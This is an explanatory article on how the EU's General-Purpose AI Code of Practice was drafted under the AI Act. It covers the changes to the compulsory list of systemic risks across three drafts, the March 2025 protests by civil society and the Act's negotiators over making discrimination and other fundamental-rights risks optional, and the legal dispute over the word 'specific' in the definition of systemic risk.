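# Scientists' and civil society's objections to weakening the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

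## What the Code is and how it was drafted

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that AI companies can follow to show that they comply with the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, which are used in chatbots and many other products. Thirteen independent experts began writing it in September 2024 and released three drafts before the final text of 10 July 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces those rules, chose the experts and organised their work. During the drafting, AI scientists, Nobel laureates, rights groups, authors' unions and the lawmakers who had negotiated the underlying law protested that the text was getting weaker. Some large technology companies complained that it went further than the law.

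### The duties in the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, mostly covers AI systems, meaning finished applications, but one chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its "provider". In non-binding guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.

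The European Commission's *Article 53*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, sets out four duties for every provider of such a model. The provider must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give separate information to companies that build on the model, so that a firm making a recruitment tool, for example, understands the model's limits and can meet its own duties under the Act. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for recognising and respecting rights holders' opt-outs. Finally, it must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, but not from the copyright policy or the public summary.

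Heavier duties fall on providers of models with systemic risk, which in the Act means, roughly, a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and that can spread at scale. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a page on the reference site that this AI-risk non-profit runs, reproduces the four extra requirements. The provider must

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
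- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Open-source release brings no exemption here.

A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines for general-purpose models, has high-impact capabilities and therefore carries systemic risk. According to the European Commission, a provider must notify it within two weeks if a model meets this threshold or will meet it. The provider can argue in the notification that the model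 is less capable than its training compute suggests. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties no longer apply; otherwise, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

### What a code of practice is

Articles 53 and 55 of the Act are short. A company that reads only the Act cannot tell whether the duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" calls for a two-page memo or a year of laboratory testing. Codes of practice are meant to make clear what the regulator expects. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, the two bodies that adopt EU laws, had proposed them in its version of the Act. They were added during the final closed-door negotiations, apparently after France, Germany and Italy had argued in late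 2023 for self-regulation in place of untested legal norms.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* gives the legal basis for the Code. The AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of codes. Together with the AI Board, which represents the member states, it must aim to ensure that the codes cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including the type and nature of the systemic risks and the procedures for assessing them. A code should contain commitments or measures, with key performance indicators "as appropriate", and the drafting must take due account of the interests of everyone concerned, "including affected persons".

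Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission insists that the Code creates no obligations beyond those already in the Act. The Code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard, the usual instrument of EU product law. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, whereas one that follows a code has only a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. But no standard for general-purpose models was available when the duties began to apply. In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) expected standards only "in a few years".

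Until then, a provider that does not follow an approved code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" under both articles, and the Commission judges whether they are adequate. Signatories do not have to do this. In the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office promised that for signatories the Commission would focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. It also promised that for the year from 2 August 2025, when the duties began to apply, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission can also count commitments under a code in a company's favour when it sets a fine.

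This is why people fought over a voluntary code. If a risk is taken off the Code's compulsory list, Article 55 still applies, and the Commission could in principle hold a company to that wider duty. But if enforcement consists mainly of checking whether signatories follow the Code, then in practice the Code defines what the law requires of them. A gap in the Code would matter most for the largest developers, since only they have to address systemic risk.

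The Act originally allowed the Commission to formally approve a code through an implementing act, giving it "general validity" throughout the EU. An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), removed that option from 27 July 2026. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity. The amendments did not postpone providers' duties, as the law firm Steptoe (2026) points out. The Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, though providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into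 compliance.

### Who wrote it, and how

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024, days before the Act entered into force, and opened a public consultation that drew 427 submissions. To take part, companies had to show existing or planned operations in the EU, civil society organisations needed a presence there and a legitimate interest, and academics needed only relevant expertise. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening plenary on 30 September. By the end, the European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

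Of the four working groups, one dealt with transparency and copyright for all providers. The other three dealt with systemic risk, one covering risk identification and assessment, one technical mitigation, and one companies' internal governance. The groups' thirteen chairs and vice-chairs (the "Chairs") drafted the Code, unpaid. Most had a background in computer science or AI governance, and only those responsible for copyright were lawyers. A majority worked at institutions outside the EU, in the United States, Britain and Canada.

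In a typical round, the Chairs published a draft and met the working groups, where participants could comment aloud, ask questions and answer polls. Participants then sent written comments through an online platform. The Chairs also reported to the AI Board and to a working group of the European Parliament. Model providers had separate workshops with the Chairs, and the AI Office promised to share the minutes with all participants. Article 56 of the Act gives some support for treating providers separately, since it allows the AI Office to invite them "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". A separate dispute arose over whether providers benefited too much from this arrangement.

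Drafting moved quickly, with comments on the first draft closing at noon on 28 November 2024, two weeks after publication. The Chairs received 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), and released a second draft three weeks after comments closed.

Nobody voted on the drafts. The committees that write European technical standards have to work towards consensus, but the Chairs could adopt a rule that most participants disliked or drop one that most of them wanted. However, the AI Office had selected the Chairs, gave them legal advice and would later help decide whether the final Code was adequate, and the Code would have been of little use without the companies' signatures. It is therefore hard to say who was responsible for a given change between drafts. The Chairs also signed a confidentiality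 declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees, so the best evidence of their reasons is what they published at the time.

### Three drafts and a final text

The first draft, *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, came out on 14 November 2024. Its 36 pages contained rules for all providers, a taxonomy of systemic risks, and measures for providers of models that carry those risks. In an opening statement, the Chairs invited comments from participants and observers. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the plan at that point was to hold four drafting rounds up to April 2025 and finish the final version by 1 May, one day before the Act's deadline.

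The second draft followed on 19 December and was nearly twice as long, at 66 pages. The Chairs reorganised the text into commitments and measures to implement them. They also added preliminary examples of key performance indicators, which outsiders could use to check whether a company was meeting a commitment. Comments were due by 15 January 2025, and the AI Office expected the next draft in the week of 17 February.

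The third draft came out on 11 March, about three weeks late, as four documents. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes a "more streamlined structure" of 18 commitments, two for all providers and 16 for providers of models with systemic risk. This draft dropped the performance indicators. In *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Chairs wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and that nobody should expect indicators in the final version. The Act asks for indicators only "as appropriate", so the Chairs could leave them out, but doing so removed one way to hold signatories to their commitments. The safety section alone took up 61 pages, almost as many as the entire second draft, so length does not show whether the text had become weaker. Most of the protests listed below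 concern this version. Comments closed on 30 March, and the Commission still expected a final Code in May.

The 2 May deadline passed without a finished code. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks late. The delay had no direct legal penalty, because the Commission could write common rules itself only once a later deadline, 2 August, had passed without a finished code. But it left companies just over three weeks to study the text before their duties began. The AI Office and the AI Board published their assessment of the Code's adequacy on 1 August, one day before the later deadline.

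The final Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two are for all providers, and the third is only for those whose models carry systemic risk. Marcelin and Apraxine count 40 measures in the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists three in the Transparency chapter and five in the Copyright chapter, which leaves 32 for the Safety and Security chapter. The safety chapter requires a company to write a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risk across its models. The company must also send the AI Office a Model Report on each model before placing that model on the market.

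The guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover are separate from the Code. So is the template for the public summary of training content, which the AI Office wrote in-house. Every provider must use the template, whether or not it has signed the Code.

### The main protests, by date

- 17 February 2025: Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, raises concerns about the second draft before a parliamentary committee, as reported in Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*.
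- 18 March 2025: the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, responds to the third draft with CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).
- 22 March 2025: the European associations of literary translators (CEATL), journalists (EFJ) and writers (EWC) announce a letter to the Commission and the AI Board, according to the language-industry site Slator (2025).
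- 25 March 2025: eight negotiators of the Act write to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. The signatories of Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, whose sending Fortune (2025) reported, are Brando Benifei, Carme Artigas, Axel Voss, Deirdre Clune, Petar Vitanov, Svenja Hahn, Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky.
- By 31 March 2025, when MLex's *EU's AI code doesn't protect fundamental rights, children, NGOs say* (2025) appeared: sixteen organisations and individuals sign CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), among them 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19, Avaaz, the European Writers' Council and The Future Society.
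- 30 April 2025: Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, publishes *Coded for privileged access*, a report that 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) cites.
- 25 June 2025: more than 40 signatories write to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, including the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). Accounts are in CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* and CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*.
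- 9 July 2025: over 50 organisations, including Access Now, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe and the consumer federation BEUC, write to Virkkunen, mainly about the Act as a whole, as Euronews' *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* (2025) reported.
- Around 10 July 2025: Benifei, Voss, Lagodinsky, van Sparrentak and Michael McNamara, all members of the European Parliament, write about the final text, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

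## How rights risks became optional, and the protests of March 2025

Apart from the authors' associations, the people who protested in March 2025 objected mainly to one change in the third draft. The Chairs had removed large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess, cutting the list from five to four. They moved it to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration", which also listed privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images (NCII). The objectors said that the Code now treated fundamental rights as optional. That was roughly the effect, although the wording was not quite so loose and most rights risks had never been compulsory.

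### The risk lists in the three drafts

All three drafts sorted risks into two groups. Providers had to assess every risk in the main group but had some discretion over the rest, and the amount of discretion changed from draft to draft.

The first draft listed six compulsory risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks; loss of control over autonomous models; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. The Chairs wrote that providers "may" identify others, such as major accidents or large-scale invasions of privacy. They mentioned child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) only in an open question, which asked participants how the list should deal with them.

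In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the number fell to five, but only because the Chairs merged automated AI research into "loss of human oversight". Discrimination stayed, with a fuller description. The Chairs had in mind models that help make high-stakes decisions about large numbers of people, and biases that spread from one model into many products. They excluded lawful expression and intentional misuse, so a model that marked down women's job applications unprompted could count, but not one that did so on an employer's instructions. The secondary list became stricter. Under the first draft, providers could ignore privacy infringements, surveillance, CSAM and NCII, but now they had to consider them when looking for further systemic risks.

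The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept four compulsory risks and moved discrimination to the appendix. In the table, "may add" means a provider was free to include the risk, and "must consider" means it had to think about the risk when identifying other risks. "Conditional" means it had to assess the risk only if two conditions held.

| Risk | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) |
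|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| CBRN | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Compulsory, under loss of human oversight | Compulsory, under loss of control |
| Manipulation | Compulsory, including disinformation and election interference | Compulsory, including election interference | Compulsory, with no mention of elections |
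| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory, except intentional misuse | Conditional |
| Privacy | May add | Must consider | Conditional |
| CSAM and NCII | Open question | Must consider | Conditional |
| Other harm to democratic processes | May add | Must consider | Conditional |
| Major accidents, harm to the environment | May add | Must consider | Conditional |

The two conditions were that the provider could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk, and that the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. If both held, the provider "shall" select the risk for assessment. The negotiators of the AI Act therefore slightly overstated the case when they called the assessment of rights risks "entirely voluntary" in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*. But the provider was the first to judge whether the conditions held, and it could easily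 dispute the one about high-impact capabilities. Older and weaker models also produce biased text and leak personal data, so a provider could argue that neither problem is specific to the most advanced models. In the second draft, the link to high-impact capabilities had been one of several considerations that the Chairs encouraged providers to use, but it was now a requirement.

The Chairs' comments helped the objectors' case. In a note on the appendix, they wrote about additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future", which sounds much more optional than the "shall" in the measure itself. But they also pointed out that a provider would have to document its selection of risks in its Model Report, which would at least let the AI Office see which risks were left out and ask why.

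Whether a risk was on the main list also determined how strictly a provider had to treat it. For each of the four compulsory risks, the provider had to define measurable tiers, including at least one at which the risk would be unacceptable. The Chairs' example for cyber offence was a model that can fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. For any other risk it selected, a provider still needed criteria for deciding what was acceptable, but no tiers. The second draft had asked for tiers for every risk that a provider identified. The Chairs said stakeholders had told them tiers might not suit the other risks. This concern has some merit, because it is harder to say at what rate of biased decisions a model becomes unacceptable than to describe a cyberattack that nobody should be able to launch, but that difficulty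 does not show that no line can be drawn.

The change to the manipulation risk also mattered for democracy. The first two drafts named election interference as an example. In the third, the Chairs defined manipulation as distorting people's behaviour so that they make decisions they would not otherwise have made, with significant harm on a large scale. Their examples were large-scale fraud, the manipulation of high-stakes decision makers, and the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics. An election campaign could still fit that definition, but "risk to democratic processes" was now listed in the appendix.

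The third draft weakened some provisions on risk but kept or strengthened others. Providers had to write at least one scenario for each risk they selected, describing how the model could lead to the harm, and the CBRN entry now covered accidents as well as attacks. Rights also still appeared elsewhere in the text. "Discriminatory bias" remained on the list of model tendencies that can give rise to systemic risk, and providers had to report serious incidents involving breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, within 15 days of learning that the model was involved. A provider could therefore have to report a case of discrimination even though it had no firm duty to look for discrimination.

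### Complaints about the second draft

Civil society groups were unhappy with the risk list even before discrimination was removed from it. Around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the website Pulse-Z reported that Sarah Andrew of the campaign group Avaaz had complained that the Code treated most risks to people's rights as extras, and that qualifying words had weakened the entries on discrimination and manipulation. Andrew warned that if the list was wrong, everything providers built on it would be wrong too. Karine Caunes, who runs the digital rights centre Digihumanism, said the process was pointless if it was only a show of fair decision-making. Some academics and campaigners were thinking of walking out.

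Andrew described the second draft accurately. Privacy, CSAM and NCII were all on the secondary list, and the Chairs had added the limits on discrimination and put "large-scale, harmful" in front of manipulation. But the first draft had already split the risks into two groups, and the second made the secondary list more demanding. Apart from the added wording on discrimination and manipulation, "dilution" is therefore a poor word for how the place of rights in the list changed between November and December 2024. It fits the change from the second draft to the third much better.

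### The joint letter and its six consequences

The civil society letter to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen went out within days of the negotiators' letter of 25 March, which it cites. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025), published on 28 March, mentions a joint civil society letter. Laura Lazaro Cabrera works at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT), which signed the letter, and David Evan Harris signed it personally. Laura Caroli helped write the AI Act as a European Parliament staffer.

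CDT and 5Rights Foundation each published a copy, with the same argument and the same sixteen signatories, counting Caunes and Digihumanism separately. The only differences are slight ones in the footnotes. Besides the better-known organisations, the signatories include the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the think tank Pour Demain, and academics in Eindhoven, Lyon and Berkeley. 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights organisation, announced the text in *Joint letter*, which put children first and argued that companies would not mitigate risks that the Code did not recognise.

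The groups acknowledged the Chairs' effort and credited the process with "many gains". They asked for child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate imagery and risks to fundamental rights to be added to the list of types of systemic risk, and they listed six consequences of leaving them in the appendix.

One objection was that the third draft would let providers choose risks from a list. The groups wanted providers to investigate their models and discover what harm they might cause, following principles set by the Code. The difference matters most for harms that nobody notices without looking. If a provider decides at the outset that its model's bias is not a systemic risk, it never writes the scenario or runs the tests that might have changed that decision.

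"Downstream" companies, which build products on a model, would also have to find the rights risks that the provider had not assessed. They might have less information for this, because the provider could argue that it need not tell them about risks it had not selected. The maker of a recruitment tool, for example, can check how the tool ranks applicants, but it cannot search the model's training data for the source of a bias. CDT's separate analysis of 18 March noted that the draft required providers to document how they looked for biases, personal data and CSAM in their training data, but not to pass this on to downstream companies. Providers did promise to share any further information that those companies needed to understand the model's capabilities and limits, but CDT doubted that they would share much unless the Code compelled them to.

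The groups also expected independent external assessment to achieve less, because outside assessors would examine only the risks that the provider had identified. If a provider had left out discrimination, the assessors could do excellent work on cyberattacks and biological weapons without ever considering discrimination. CDT pointed out that the draft did not oblige assessors to look for mistakes in the provider's selection of risks. This is probably the most serious of the six consequences, since external assessment could otherwise have caught a self-serving selection.

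The Code's treatment of fundamental rights would probably also affect the harmonised standard that European standards bodies will later write for general-purpose models, since the Chairs described the Code as a possible bridge to that standard. The groups complained that the appendix mentioned fundamental rights only for information and did not indicate where an investigation should start. CDT added that the Act allows the Commission to write its own rules if a standard does not address fundamental rights well enough, and found it "perplexing" that a code with the same gap should be acceptable.

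Finally, the groups said that the draft departed from international consensus. They quoted the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which counts NCII, CSAM, biased outputs and privacy violations among the well-established harms of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, who edited that report, was also one of the Code's Chairs. The report is good evidence that these harms are real. It is weaker evidence about what belongs on the Code's list, because it covers general-purpose AI as a whole, while the Act defines systemic risk more narrowly.

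The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI is a closer parallel. Developers commit under it to pay attention to risks that include harmful bias and privacy violations. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, Recital 110, which explains systemic risk in the Act, comes almost entirely from that code. CDT made a similar argument about international practice but overstated it by saying that the draft omitted environmental risks altogether, when the appendix lists them.

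### Building on companies' own safety frameworks

The Chairs argued that the shorter list followed from the Act, which they said ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. Both the groups and the Act's negotiators disputed this. The Chairs also had practical arguments. In an explainer that accompanied the third draft and that the joint letter quotes, they said they wanted to "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by using a kind of safety framework that "many companies are already using". Such a framework typically describes which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The Chairs cited nine such frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere, Amazon and xAI.

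This was a sensible way to win signatures for a voluntary code, and it was realistic about procedure. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected passages from leading companies' public documents relevant to each safety measure in the third draft.

The groups replied that existing frameworks are a poor guide to what the law demands. They wrote that only one of the nine set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse content meaningfully, and that many, such as those of Meta and Google, left out bias and discrimination. The first claim is hard to verify because the groups didn't name the exception or explain what they meant by "meaningfully". It also covers only the frameworks that the Chairs cited. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, included others in its comparison from the same month,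 such as those of G42, IBM and Samsung.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies tend to concentrate on predefined risk categories, such as CBRN and cyber offence, and that most score near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. This lends weight to the groups' concern about letting companies choose risks from a list. But it does not establish how many frameworks deal with human rights, and a company may test for bias or filter out CSAM under another policy. NVIDIA's framework, one of the nine, is also an odd model for the Code because the company is not currently developing frontier models, according to the version that applies from August 2025 (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, 2025).

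The underlying disagreement was about whether the Code should base its list of compulsory risks on industry practice. Even if every company's framework ignored human rights, the Chairs could answer that the Code has to start somewhere. But if the list is based on industry practice, any risk that companies have so far left out of their frameworks also stays out of the Code, which then mostly repeats what they already do. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute on AI and society that signed the joint letter, took a middle position. It saw "considerable value" in turning existing practices into a shared standard for all companies, but thought the Code would for now be more useful as a compliance tool than as a way of raising safety standards.

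Concern about Europe's competitiveness may also have played a part. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, one participant at a workshop for civil society on 24 March spoke of the need to reduce requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The workshop was held under the Chatham House Rule, which bars people from revealing who said what, so readers cannot tell whether the speaker was one of the Chairs.

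### Models, products and other laws

The other practical argument was that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished products than in models. For example, a landlord's use of a language model to rank tenants can lead to discrimination, and the landlord or the maker of the ranking tool knows far more about that use than the model's provider. In the third draft, the Chairs stressed that some of the risks they had dropped were serious, but concluded that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws would address them better.

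The groups replied that the Act requires providers to address systemic risks throughout a model's life, even if others have a duty to address them too. They also argued that many risks to rights come from how a company trains, sets up and fine-tunes a model. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues gave the example of LAION-5B, a dataset used to train some popular models. Researchers found CSAM in it, but only because the dataset was open. Most training data is not, so often only the provider can search and clean it. Companies that build products on a model cannot remove such images once the model has learned from them. This is a strong reply on CSAM, although the article does not show that these models were advanced enough to fall under the Code's safety rules.

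In the second draft, one of the Chairs' criteria for putting a risk on the compulsory list was that a provider could meaningfully assess it. They accepted that a provider might sometimes be able to assess a risk without being able to mitigate it. By that reasoning, a provider that cannot control how a landlord uses its model could be asked to do less mitigation, but should still assess the risk. The Chairs removed the practical criteria from the third draft, explaining that such criteria might change over time and depend on each company's situation.

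CDT examined the laws on which the Chairs relied and found gaps in each:

- The AI Act's own rules on fundamental rights mostly apply to high-risk systems. A product can contain a model with systemic risk without being high-risk itself. Even if it is, its maker has to manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by providing technical information, and redesigning the product does not change the model underneath. The separate duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment covers public authorities and only some private companies.
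- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, can apply to models. But the European Data Protection Board has said that authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and it left providers to choose among possible safeguards. CDT wanted the Code to settle which of them providers should use.
- The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A model provider that runs no such service has no such duty.
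- The Digital Markets Act applies to the core services of companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". It does not cover every model provider, and it contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.

CDT's analysis shows that the Chairs were too confident in calling these risks "better addressed" elsewhere. But the Code may not have been able to close the gaps, because its safety rules cover so few models. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 25 models would come under the rules on systemic risk. The drafters expected those rules to affect 5 to 15 companies at any one time. Most models that might discriminate or leak personal data would have been outside the safety rules under any of the three drafts, but the 25 covered models were probably the ones that the most other products would depend on.

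CDT also cited evidence that did not depend on other laws. Research on African American English found that larger models can be more prejudiced against the dialect even though they understand it better. If so, at least one form of discrimination can get worse as models become more capable, so a provider could not dismiss it as a leftover from weaker models. Research on one dialect cannot settle whether discrimination in general is specific to the most advanced models, but it is a good reason to test for it.

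Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues used the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to show what the third draft might mean in practice. Its makers' statements suggested that R1 was below the computing threshold for systemic risk, but the Commission could still designate it, for example because of its number of users. They argued that DeepSeek could then sign the Code without having to address harmful bias or disinformation at all. This overstates the case, because these risks would remain compulsory if they met the two conditions, and Article 55 of the Act would apply in any case. Still, the Commission might designate a model largely because many people use it, and under the draft its provider could then set aside a risk that comes from wide use, on the ground that the risk has nothing to do with advanced capabilities.

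### What the groups said separately

Individual organisations were often less critical of the third draft than the joint letter was. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said that the safeguards had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft and that the range of risks had narrowed. But Marcus also called the draft "significant progress", and welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from independent assessment and that gave the authorities information before a model's release. Marcus noted that testing, monitoring and transparency would cost only a small fraction of what a company spends on computing power to train such a model. This weakens the case for shortening the list of risks to save companies money.

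CDT praised the tiers of unacceptable risk, which it understood as red lines, and a new requirement that providers describe how they would decide not to release a model if their safeguards were inadequate. It objected strongly to the new list because it valued these rules, and neither the red lines nor the stronger external assessment would do much for fundamental rights while they stayed in the appendix.

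WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video and technology, also called the draft a step forward. But while the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT thought the draft improved external assessment, WITNESS thought it weakened the requirements, because a provider could avoid outside assessment by relying on its own expertise or on a comparison with a similarly safe model. It wanted independent assessment by default. It also argued that providers should not be the only ones to decide which systemic risks to assess, and that evaluations should look at how models affect different groups of people in real use. The draft asked providers to consult such groups only "where possible and relevant".

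BEUC's *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025) was the most polite of the responses. The consumer federation thanked the Chairs for their openness and for the workshop of 24 March, and welcomed a rule that providers must keep a model's documentation for ten years after withdrawing it. It mainly criticised the draft's approach to transparency and its list of systemic risks, partly because it did not expect large changes so late in the process. It accepted that the Act limited what the Chairs could do, but thought it still left them ample room to protect consumers better.

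The harshest criticism came from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the four working groups. It called the optional assessment of risks to fundamental rights "UNACCEPTABLE" and said that it contradicted Article 56(4) of the Act. That paragraph mentions the interests of affected people, so it supports a complaint that the Chairs gave those interests too little weight, but it does not specify which risks a code must require signatories to assess. CAIDP also proposed that wherever the Code said signatories "are encouraged" to do something, it should say they "commit to" doing it.

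## Whether the AI Act allowed a narrower list, and what the final text did

The Chairs defended their shorter list partly on legal grounds, saying that the AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If so, that would be a good reason not to make every provider assess discrimination or privacy risks. The Act's negotiators replied that the Chairs were rewriting it. Much of this dispute is about the word "specific" in the Act's definition of systemic risk. The final Code kept that word as a condition, but providers now have to look for risks to fundamental rights before they can dismiss them.

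### The definition of systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines systemic risk in a single sentence. A risk is systemic only if all of the following are true:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". This clause ties the risk to what the most advanced models can do.
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market".
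- That impact comes from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- The risk can spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

Fundamental rights are therefore part of the definition, but only as one way in which a risk can affect the market. If the definition is read literally, a model that damaged many people's privacy without much economic effect would pose no systemic risk. It is unclear how literally to read it. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, summarise the middle clauses as requiring the risk to be significant for rights, health, safety or society, with no separate test for the market, but elsewhere in the paper they criticise the Act for restricting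 systemic risk to effects on the EU market. Karathanasis (2025), in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, also finds the definition ambiguous, partly because "high-impact" and "significant impact" overlap, and asks whether providers will exploit the ambiguity. A provider could, for example, accept that a risk is serious but deny that it is systemic under the Act.

The most problematic word in the definition is "specific". On a strict reading, a risk counts only if the most advanced models pose it and weaker models do not. That would exclude ordinary discrimination, but also much else. Even cyber offence would be hard to keep on the list, because weaker models can also write phishing emails and simple malware. And because the most advanced models keep changing, a risk could drop out of the definition as soon as cheaper models posed it too, which is when more people would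 be exposed to it.

On a looser reading, a risk qualifies if advanced capabilities make it much worse, even if weaker models also pose it to some degree. This fits the Code's own compulsory risks better. The entry on CBRN weapons, for instance, covers models that significantly lower the barriers for attackers, not only models that make an attack possible for the first time. Discrimination could then qualify too, but somebody would have to show that it gets worse as models advance.

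Recital 110, which explains the definition, is more favourable to the objectors. Its examples of systemic risk include negative effects on democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also refers to international work that identifies harmful bias and harm to privacy as risks needing attention. Recitals do not bind on their own, as the explanatory site that hosts *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* points out, although courts read the articles in their light. Recital 110 is therefore good evidence that the legislators thought discrimination could be a systemic risk, but it cannot override the word "specific" in Article 3(65).

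Article 51 sets out which models belong to the class with systemic risk. These are models with high-impact capabilities and models that the Commission designates using criteria in an annex, including the number of business users and end users. Hacker and colleagues argue that a model with high-impact capabilities should belong to the class only if it also poses a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). Otherwise, the class would include advanced models that pose no such risk.

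### The Chairs' reading

The Chairs responsible for the safety chapter stated their reading most plainly on the day the final Code came out, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote that the "core component" of the definition is that the risk is specific to capabilities at or beyond those of the most advanced models, which was also why they had expected the safety rules to apply to only a handful of companies. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or make the presumption easier to contest. They also asked it to state in its enforcement priorities that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

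The wording of the Act supports this reading. The word "specific" appears in a binding article, so the Chairs could not ignore it when writing the code. The European Commission puts the link to high-impact capabilities first when it explains the definition. There is also a practical argument for this reading. Hacker and colleagues note that general-purpose models invariably risk leaking personal information and making false statements about people. If those risks were enough to classify a model as posing systemic risk, they write, nearly every general-purpose model would qualify.

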